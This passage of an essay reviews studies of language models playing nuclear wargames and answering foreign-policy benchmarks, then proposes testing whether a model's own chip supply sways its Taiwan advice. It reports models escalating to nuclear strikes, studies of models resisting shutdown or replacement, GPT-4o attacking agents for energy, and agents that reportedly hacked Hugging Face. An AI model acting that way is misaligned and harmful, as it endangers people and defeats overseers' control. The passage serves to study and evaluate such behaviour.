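Every model escalated at the start, even when the game opened without a conflict, and none clearly de-escalated later. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and by Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm used nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

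Developers have since replaced all five models, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models learn to escalate from academic writing about war, which focuses on how crises get worse. If they are right, it would make sense for nuclear strategists to write with AI readers in mind, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests.

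In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more recent models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models saw the descriptions of the options but not the scores.

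In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases random accidents built into the game pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

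GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak on the scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, the share of games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold rose from 17 to 100 per cent, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result matters for Taiwan because the argument that China should act before American chipmaking becomes independent gives China a deadline. An official who mentioned that deadline to an AI adviser might get more aggressive advice than one who left it out.

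Payne's models also reasoned towards preventive war. In every game that set a rising power against a declining one, a model argued for acting before the balance shifted. This result is less striking because the briefing included the line "this opportunity may not come again".

### Asking the same question many times

Long games are slow and expensive to repeat, so researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI use multiple-choice questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) turns 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by changing the countries involved. It measures escalation by whether a model recommends force, a threat or neither, and counts a blockade as force. Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended significantly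 more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often advised China and Russia to be less forceful than the United States and Britain.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the same group (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended either using or threatening to use them ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

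This time the models were most restrained when advising the United States, recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 10 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent when advising North Korea. This differs from the earlier benchmark, perhaps because the models are newer or because they were asked about nuclear weapons. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear crisis in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

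The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A single game therefore reveals little about a model. This makes the choices in the Taiwan table above hard to interpret, because Solopova and colleagues do not state how many times each model played.

It may seem strange that current models almost never recommend nuclear use in one study and use nuclear weapons in nearly every game in another. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

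1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

That is half the 95 per cent that Payne found. The rest probably comes from the games, in which each side can see when it is losing and has to respond to the other's last move. To learn how a model would advise a government through a long blockade, evaluators should therefore test it in long games, because its answers to single questions would make it look safer than it is.

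### Whether a model's own chips have been at stake

A model that plays a government is carrying out a task, and its choices show how it thinks that government should or would act. Current models take such roles more seriously than the 2024 models did. Jensen and colleagues closely read a sample of answers, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Organisers can also set a model's behaviour in advance. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise with NATO officers in which an AI played Russia according to priorities that the organisers had weighted beforehand. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing the attacker in a cyber exercise went after the training data and supplier connections that AI systems rely on. It did so as part of the role, so its choice of targets is not evidence of whether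 it would protect or harm other AI systems in reality.

None of these experiments told a model that its own chips were at stake, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The closest experiments threaten a model with shutdown or replacement. *SurvAIval* (2026) gives 15 models decisions about their own future and counts any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse a shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the motive. A review of earlier work, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls self-preservation only "weakly plausible". It found two studies to assess, both built on artificial emergencies. In one, the model could keep pursuing its goal only by taking harmful action, so it may have been solving the problem it was given. Neither study tested whether a model would gather resources or act early against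 a distant threat, as protecting a chip supply would require.

Another experiment, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), gave simulated agents a limited supply of energy, a resource slightly more like chips. GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. GPT-4.1 and two Claude models never attacked. The percentages are rough because they appear to come from about six trials of each kind.

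Real misconduct could eventually be better evidence than staged tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an early attempt to study such misconduct. Three researchers worked at OpenAI to understand how its agents had behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Researchers could test whether a model's own need for chips affects its advice by giving it two versions of the same Taiwan crisis. One would mention only the government's interests. The other would add that TSMC makes the chips the model runs on and that a blockade would stop new deliveries. The model should advise China, because an adviser to the United States would already have reason to protect the fabs. If the added fact made the model less willing to recommend a blockade, that would be some evidence that it was trying to protect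 its own supply, though it might only have inferred that the researchers wanted it to act self-interested.

Because answers vary so much, the test would need many of them. A common rule for the number needed in each version is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the average rate of the answer in question and *d* is the difference to be detected. Suppose that the model recommends a blockade 25 per cent of the time in the first version and 20 per cent in the second. Then *p* is 0.225, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 1,100. This is well within reach, since the nuclear benchmark collected more than 47,000 answers from each model.
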